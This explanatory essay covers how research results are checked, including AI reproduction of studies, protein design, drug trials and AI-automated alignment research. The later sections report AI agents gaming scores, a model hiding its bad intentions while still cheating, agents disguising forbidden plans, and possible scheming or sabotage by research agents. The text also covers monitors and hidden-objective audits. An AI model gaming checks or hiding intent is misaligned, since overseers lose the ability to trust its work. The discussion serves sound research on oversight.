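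Other results cannot be divided into steps. A model might predict that a new protein will bind to its target based on its resemblance to thousands of others that did. A challenger could cite similar-looking proteins that do not bind, but the judge would have no decisive step to examine, so a laboratory test would be a better check.

Sometimes the truth gives a debater no advantage. In one of Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. The difficulty is worse when the decisive evidence is missing. Irving and colleagues compare this to debating whether a coin landed heads or tails when nobody can look at the coin. A debate about whether Toner-Rodgers's data existed would have had the same problem unless the judge could see the company's records.

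## Replication, laboratory tests and clinical trials

Debaters and peer reviewers can only use evidence that somebody has already collected. To learn whether a drug works or a survey result replicates, researchers have to collect new data. Such a test may take a year and hundreds of patients, but the people running it often don't need to know how anyone arrived at the claim.

### Three ways to repeat a study

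Researchers can reproduce a study, replicate it with new data, or check its robustness by analyzing the original data in a different but reasonable way, for example with another definition of the outcome.

The largest comparison of these checks is SCORE, a project that began in 2019 and in which 865 collaborators examined social and behavioral research. The Center for Open Science describes the results, which appeared in 2026.

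| Check | Data | Analysis | What SCORE found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Original | Original | About half of the claims came out precisely, and about three-quarters at least approximately |
| Robustness check | Original | Different | About a third of reanalyses came close to the original effect, but most reached the same conclusion |
| Replication | New | Same question | About half of the claims gave a statistically significant result with the original pattern |

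Success on one check was only modestly correlated with success on the others, so a claim that reproduces exactly may still fail to replicate.

The replication rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. The SCORE paper *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Thirteen ways of judging success gave rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent, with a median of 49.3 percent.

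Even real effects were usually smaller in the replication. The median effect shrank by more than half. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* notes that some decline is expected because the teams replicated only positive results. Suppose a treatment's true effect is 0.20 and studies estimate it with a standard error of 0.15. An estimate is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 0.15, or about 0.29. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate of this effect will be at least 47 percent too high, even if every study was done correctly.

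According to The New York Times (2026), the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues tried to replicate 100 psychology papers and matched the original results of only 39. In a later project on cancer biology, fewer than half of 50 experiments replicated.

Reproduction often fails simply because researchers cannot get the materials. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that most results can be reproduced when data and code are available, but that most papers still do not share them.

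### AI systems that reproduce studies

In 2024 the Institute for Replication, which organizes checks of published social science, ran a randomized trial of AI assistance. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the article, data or code themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose robustness checks.

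| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams with AI assistance were not detectably faster than teams without it, and they found less than half as many major errors. AI-led teams were slower than both. They did not raise detectably more false alarms, so their main weakness was overlooking errors.

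The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and later systems do much better at the first task. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 papers, with 221 results to check. With no human help, Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4 percent of the results right and OpenAI's Codex 62.1 percent. Claude Code got every result right in 78.0 percent of the papers and Codex in 35.8 percent. These rates are lower because a single wrong result makes the whole paper count as a failure. If each result independently has a 93.4 percent chance of being right, all the results in a paper with four will be right 76 percent of the time.

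These rates measure the agents' skill, since Alizadeh and colleagues chose results that people had already reproduced. They also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognized all ten as impossible when they had only the study materials. When they could also read the published article, Claude Code's success rate on these tasks fell to 63.3 percent and Codex's to 90 percent, because the agents tended to take the expected numbers from the article. A prompt encouraging them to match the published results lowered Codex's rate further, to 60 percent, but not Claude Code's, which was 70 percent. Ten tasks are too few for precise rates, but an agent that checks a paper should evidently not see the published results first.

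In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers, but withheld the results and the original code. The agents had to write the analysis from scratch. More than 80 percent of the best agent's estimates fell within the usual margin of error (1.96 standard errors) of the published ones. Most of the failures occurred because the papers did not fully describe their methods.

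Missing data was the main obstacle in medicine. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent check 2,190 claims from 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. It reproduced 77.4 percent of them, usually to within 5 percent of the published number. The agent could not reproduce 420 claims, and Liu and colleagues attributed 251 of these failures to problems with the data and 48 to the agent's mistakes.

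Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 per study for reproduction by people across ten leading economics journals. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) estimates that an AI agent reduced researchers' effort by a factor of four to six in three case studies, at a cost of about $34 for the model. At that rate, 20 hours of work would shrink to between three and five, which the $34 does not cover. In the genomics case, an expert had to explain to the agent how a collection of improvised scripts fitted together.

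### What a reproduced result leaves open

Results based on invented data can reproduce perfectly. If Toner-Rodgers had supplied made-up laboratory records and the code that analyzed them, an agent rerunning the code would have obtained his reported 44 percent increase in new materials. Honestly collected data can also reproduce a wrong result. If an instrument is badly calibrated, its readings give the same wrong average every time someone recalculates it.

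A paper's analysis may also be only one of many reasonable ones. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that giving AI agents different personas was enough to make them report opposing conclusions from the same data. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had analyzed, the agents reproduced 72 percent of the gap between researchers with different ideologies. A single AI reanalysis that agrees with a paper is therefore weak evidence that the conclusion is robust.

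Miao and colleagues suggest running many analyses and examining the full range of results. If only 30 of 1,000 plausible analyses gave an effect as large as the published one, readers would know that the finding depended on unusual choices. Agents can run a thousand analyses of one paper, which was rarely practical for people.

Agreement with the original paper can also be a poor measure of accuracy. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had a language model reanalyze 180 SCORE studies. When the model produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion 80 percent of the time but closely matched the effect size in only 24 percent of studies. In 82 studies that people had also reanalyzed, the model reached the original conclusion 95 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the people.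 The model was given the papers and told to test their specific claims, whereas the people may have chosen their own approaches. The model's estimates correlated only weakly with the people's, so it may have followed the papers' reasoning more closely without being more accurate.

Automated robustness checks can also create work for experts. Liu and colleagues' agent tried alternative analyses on 579 findings it had fully reproduced and flagged 55 as potentially fragile. Experts examined ten of these warnings, rejected nine and said one needed further review. In computational physics, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an agent that raised substantive concerns about about two-fifths of 111 papers. Without a similar expert review, nobody can say how many of those papers are wrong.

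### Proteins that nobody needs to understand

Researchers can measure in a laboratory whether a protein binds to its target without knowing why a model gave it a particular shape. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reported binding for all five targets the company tried. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional structures, and specialized biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test.

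*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 protein designs tested in the laboratory, or 10.9 percent, bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported a success rate of 19 percent. The comparison is rough because success rates depend on the targets and on how strong a signal counts as binding.

A success rate of 11 percent is useful here because the test identifies the designs that fail, although it would be terrible for a mathematician's proofs. If each design independently has a 10.9 percent chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 26 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that binds.

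In a second round, the model changed parts of existing antibodies. For six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, 128 of 182 redesigned versions (70 percent) bound their targets. For five antibodies used as treatments, 179 of 272 fragments (66 percent) could still bind. These rates are much higher than in the first round, but the model started from proteins that already worked.

The second premise fails for such designs, because the person running the test doesn't need expertise in everything the model drew on. But the test supports only the narrow claim that a protein binds its target. The protein may still stick to other proteins, provoke a harmful immune reaction, or fail to block a disease. Each possibility needs its own test.

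### The A-Lab's disputed materials

Sometimes a test result needs an expert to interpret it. In November 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, in which robots mixed and heated powders to make compounds that computers had predicted. They reported that it had made 41 of 58 new compounds in 17 days. To identify each product, the A-Lab passed X-rays through it, and software compared the resulting pattern with the patterns expected from possible structures.

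Robert Palgrave, the chemist who later doubted Toner-Rodgers's study, reexamined the evidence with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and other colleagues. They concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. In many of the predicted compounds, each metal had its own positions in a regular arrangement. In the actual products, the metals had probably mixed at random, which would make the products already known compounds. The software had not properly considered these disordered versions, which can produce X-ray patterns very similar to those of the ordered ones.

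The A-Lab's leaders acknowledged that a person could analyze the patterns better, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots carried out the experiments quickly, yet specialists in crystal structures had to work out what the robots had made. More robots would not have removed the need for these specialists. The fourth premise is therefore stronger for tests that produce a pattern someone must interpret than for tests of whether a protein binds.

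### A drug trial that takes a year

The AI-generated drug candidate rentosertib is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced in September that the first patient had received a dose in a phase 3 trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

The phase III trial of Rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis should enroll 320 patients at 47 centers in China, or about seven per center, as 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) reports. Researchers will assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors will know who receives which. The main measure is how fast patients' lung capacity declines over 52 weeks.

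Random assignment lets researchers judge the drug without understanding the model that designed it or exactly how the drug works. If lung capacity falls more slowly in the group that takes rentosertib, and chance is unlikely to produce a difference that large, the drug is the best explanation. But measuring this takes 52 weeks, however much expertise or computing power researchers have.

Even a successful trial would leave some questions open. Suppose half of the patients take the drug and it causes a serious side effect in one person in 1,000. The chance that any of the 160 patients has it is only about 15 percent. Doctors would probably discover such an effect only after many more people had taken the drug.

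### How much laboratories could test

Cory-Wright argues that laboratory experiments and clinical trials cannot easily grow as fast as the supply of AI-generated ideas. Testing ten drugs like rentosertib in trials of 320 patients each would require 3,200 patients with the same disease. If AI multiplies the number of candidate findings tenfold and laboratory capacity stays the same, the share that laboratories can test would fall to 5 percent if they can test half of today's candidates, and to 10 percent if they can test all of them.

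A larger choice of candidates can make each test more productive, even though the number of tests stays the same. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 tests a year and 10 percent of candidates are good. With 100 candidates, it finds 10 good ones. With 1,000 candidates, it can first use a cheap screen that passes 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad. That leaves 80 good candidates and 90 bad ones, so testing 100 of them finds about 47 good ones.

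The advantage disappears if AI adds mostly bad candidates. If only 1 percent of the 1,000 are good, the screen passes 8 good candidates and 99 bad ones, and 100 tests find between 7 and 8 good ones on average. Producing more candidates therefore leads to more verified results only if enough of them are good or the screening is accurate enough. As in Jones's model of slow tasks, faster testing would help in either case.

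Real screens may be much weaker than the one in the example. Specialized models helped select OpenAI's protein designs, but 89 percent of the designs still failed. One aim of SCORE was to test whether AI could predict which studies are trustworthy, but the Center for Open Science says the predictions of experts and machines were only modestly related to how claims fared on the three checks.

### Choosing what to test

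The findings most likely to be true are not always the best ones to test. If people will act on a finding unless a test refutes it, one way to compare tests is

value of a test = (chance that the finding is wrong × harm from acting on it) / cost of the test

One way to score a test is to multiply the chance that a finding is wrong by the harm that acting on it would then do, and divide by the cost of the test. If a finding about teaching has a 50 percent chance of being wrong and a school system would waste $200,000 by acting on it, a $10,000 test scores 10. If a medical finding has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and could do $100 million of harm, a $5 million trial scores 2. A test that scores below 1 costs more than it can be expected to save. The formula assumes that tests are conclusive, and it leaves out the benefits that people lose when they ignore a true finding because nobody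 has tested it.

Forecasters can estimate the chance that a finding is wrong. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposed using forecasters' scores to decide which expensive replications to do first. Laboratories should still choose some findings at random, because if they test only those that a screen or a forecaster selects, they will never learn what the selection misses. A random sample also lets them estimate how many untested findings would replicate. If 50 of 100 randomly chosen findings replicate, the rate for the whole group is probably between 40 and 60 percent.

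New data sometimes costs very little. Briggs points out in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* that researchers could automatically retest claims based on regular surveys whenever a new wave of answers arrives. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out a replication without being given the new data.

Researchers can also hold back part of the data in advance. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* warns that thousands of agents searching one open dataset would find many patterns that arose by chance. It suggests letting them explore a public dataset and confirming their findings on a private one. If agents test 1,000 false ideas at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 50 will appear to succeed. A second test at the same threshold on independent private data would leave two or three. But private data from the same study cannot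 correct a measurement flaw that affects both datasets. For years, experiments on animal behavior will also need people to do the physical work.

Ryan Briggs, a political scientist at the University of Guelph, expects attention and adjudication to become the scarce resources in research. Adjudication means deciding how far to believe a claim. He thinks AI will soon be able to do most of the judging of whether a claim is coherent and whether its authors tested it properly. But AI cannot determine from existing information whether the result would appear again in new data. He therefore expects the number of widely cited but unreplicated claims to keep growing.

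Briggs also thinks readers will be able to infer less from a paper's existence than they used to. When a study took months, its author had a reason to pick an idea that seemed likely to be true. An author who can have AI try hundreds of ideas may publish whichever looks best, without having believed it beforehand.

Researchers now choose what to pay attention to mostly by the names of journals, universities and authors. Briggs would judge which claims most need replication separately from which papers are best, since the second judgment depends on what each reader values. To find claims worth replicating, he suggests looking for informed disagreement in prediction markets, or for studies that many influential papers cite but nobody has replicated. He also wants authors to state what future data would best test their claims, so that someone else can run the test without first mastering the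 field.

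## Checking AI research on AI safety

Some claims about AI would be too dangerous to check by collecting new data. For example, directly testing whether a powerful AI system would seize control of its developer's computers would require giving it the chance. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, look for safer evidence. AI agents now do part of this research, so people may come to rely on AI work when deciding whether the next AI system is safe.

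A mistake in AI safety research could be unusually hard to undo. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that when an error spoils research on making AI more capable, a training run fails and people try again. But people may discover an error in the argument that a system is safe only when the system does serious harm.

### Scores, experiments and arguments

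Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, progress means improving a score, such as how rarely a model flatters its users. In what he calls normal science, people judge experiments, interpretations and mathematics. No single score decides whether the work is right, but a wrong hypothesis tends to make predictions that fail. In conceptual research, neither an experiment nor a formal proof can give the answer in time, so people have to think and argue about the question.

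Alignment research includes all three. Much of it is experimental. For example, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in other ways too. The conceptual part includes working out how an AI system might become dangerous and judging whether many separate pieces of evidence add up to a case that it is safe.

People have been good at evaluating normal science but much worse in philosophy and in predicting the future, where disagreements last for generations. Alignment experts also disagree about which work in their field is good, so an AI system that aims to match the best experts has no agreed standard to meet. More reviewing hours would not fix this, because too few people are competent to judge the work.

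Research is easier to check when its results can be scored, but the score may measure the wrong thing. Carlsmith cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide the intentions and continued to cheat on its tasks. Anyone who checked only its written reasoning would have thought its behavior had improved.

### Honest mistakes and sabotage

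People can evaluate a piece of work directly or evaluate the process that produced it. A reader might judge a physics textbook by working through its arguments or by its authors' reputations. Most judgements combine the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one. The same alibi from a much cleverer suspect would be weaker evidence.

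An AI system doing research can mislead people without any long-term plan. It might tell evaluators what they want to hear, cheat on a test, or produce work that leaves them with no idea what to think. A "scheming" system, which deceives people to gain power, would be harder to deal with. It could plant errors designed to survive review, or withhold good research. A code review that catches ordinary bugs may miss one that a programmer hid on purpose, and the sciences have rarely faced much sabotage.

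One way to evaluate the process is to train a system on easy problems and see how well it does on harder ones that people can still check. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems too hard for people to check. But a scheming system could do honest work whenever it expected a check, so Carlsmith considers it especially important to detect or prevent scheming. In 2025 he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming.

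### Agents that improved a score and gamed it

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported an experiment in which nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a scored alignment problem. The agents looked for better methods of weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

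(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The student is the strong model and the teacher is the weak one. The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that reaches 64.6 percent scores 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4 percent scores 0.97.

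In the experiment, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. After five more days, the agents had reached 0.97, at a cost that Anthropic puts at about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents because they worked a combined 800 hours, while two people have at most 336 hours in a week.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They could not see the correct labels, but they could submit unlimited predictions, so they could work out a label by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. In a side task about judging computer programs, they ran the programs, which made the weak teacher irrelevant. When the researchers blocked such methods, the agents found others.

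Researchers usually test a method on unfamiliar data to expose tricks that work only on the original data. In the mathematics and coding tasks, however, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the separate tests meant to catch such methods. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying each method on entirely new datasets. The best method passed such a trial, but another failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the top methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect their own implementation was at fault.

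People could still follow the agents' methods, and checking them took Wen and colleagues far less time than inventing them would have. The researchers expect the methods to become harder to follow and check if developers reward agents only for results, because those rewards would not favor ideas that people can understand.

### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods for small open models. The experiment covered ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

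For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks. Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed on each benchmark, and the geometric mean of these shares was its overall score. If a method closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average would be 57 percent, but the geometric mean is 40 percent. An agent therefore gained little by neglecting one benchmark. The evaluators also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

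The best methods closed from 26 percent of the distance (for flattery) to 96 percent (for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring). They also beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they kept working on larger models.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced alignment researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the researchers' ideas on all seven failures for which they proposed any. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates a method's quality. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this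 as a direct comparison.

People could not rerun all 1,601 methods, so AI did most of the checking. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, which kept it from inventing a justification afterward. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and approved it only if it followed the rules. Another monitor checked that the paper matched the code.

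After the runs, AI reviewers searched the agents' records and confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others had built training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true rate could be higher because the same model did the research and confirmed the cheating, and models can judge their own work too leniently. Chen and colleagues add that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

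In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's released version. This is encouraging for the hope that each generation of AI can help align the next, but the test covered only the ten failures the researchers measured. Agents cannot improve a score for a failure that nobody has discovered. Failures that appear only after days of work would also slow agents down, because each test would take much longer.

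### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The time people have to check safety research depends partly on how much AI speeds up the development of new models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated this at Anthropic in the fall of 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

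METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's combined benchmark index gave 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

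Outsiders cannot repeat most of this analysis. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. The assessment therefore meets only half of the standard for verification by a community, because people outside Anthropic checked the claim but readers have to trust METR's check without being able to repeat it.

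METR disclosed some reasons to be cautious about its own position. Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

Access to private evidence still made a difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

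In May, METR (2026) criticized the section on risks from automated R&D in Anthropic's February report, whose conclusion rested partly on a survey that METR considered weak evidence. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Skilled outsiders can thus find gaps in a safety argument, at least when they have time and know the subject well.

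### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both since given outside evaluators ongoing access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

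Evaluators inside a company can examine both a safety result and how the company produced it. They might see how many experiments failed before one succeeded, or whether an AI agent chose the test it later passed. But there are few such evaluators. METR's eleven-week assessment took about 1,100 hours of work, assuming a 40-hour week, while the nine agents in the April experiment worked a total of 800 hours in five days.

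### Whether checkable problems are enough

Carlsmith expects the checkable part of alignment research to help with the rest. If AI agents can do experimental work as well as the best people, they can run many experiments on evaluation methods. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system's training, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the system to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. Companies have commercial reasons to solve similar problems, because they want AI to do other work that is hard to evaluate.

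He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems that do all of alignment research without first making major conceptual advances. But he doesn't think experiments would be enough for the whole path to safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the opposing case. It argues that automated research could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" even if the agents are not scheming. It focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training a model on such judgements can teach it to repeat the errors.

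*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the choice of what to measure as an example. Researchers cannot safely run a very advanced system where it could do great harm, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty, and argue that it is an adequate substitute. Simulating dangerous situations does not solve this problem if the system behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers also have to judge whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

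A large amount of research can make such an error more convincing. Ten AI-written studies that rely on the same mistaken assumption may all fail to detect the same danger, just as AI checkers can miss the same errors. A reviewer who reads ten careful studies with the same reassuring conclusion may not notice the assumption they share.

The 2026 experiments do not settle this disagreement. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems where a benchmark measures whether a method works, rather than a person judging it. They accept that their results may not extend to the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

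A better test would use models with flaws that researchers had secretly trained into them. Carlsmith mentions a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues that used this method to test whether auditors could detect hidden objectives. AI agents could choose what to measure and write a full safety assessment of each model, and people with AI assistance would decide whether to accept it. The test should also include sound models, so that reviewers could not succeed by rejecting every assessment.

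Carlsmith's optimism would gain support if reviewers reliably rejected the flawed models, even as the agents became more capable than the reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues would have the stronger case if well-written assessments repeatedly persuaded reviewers that flawed models were safe. The test would need at least 59 flawed models, all of them rejected, to show with 95 percent confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 5 percent. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of flaw that researchers had thought to plant.
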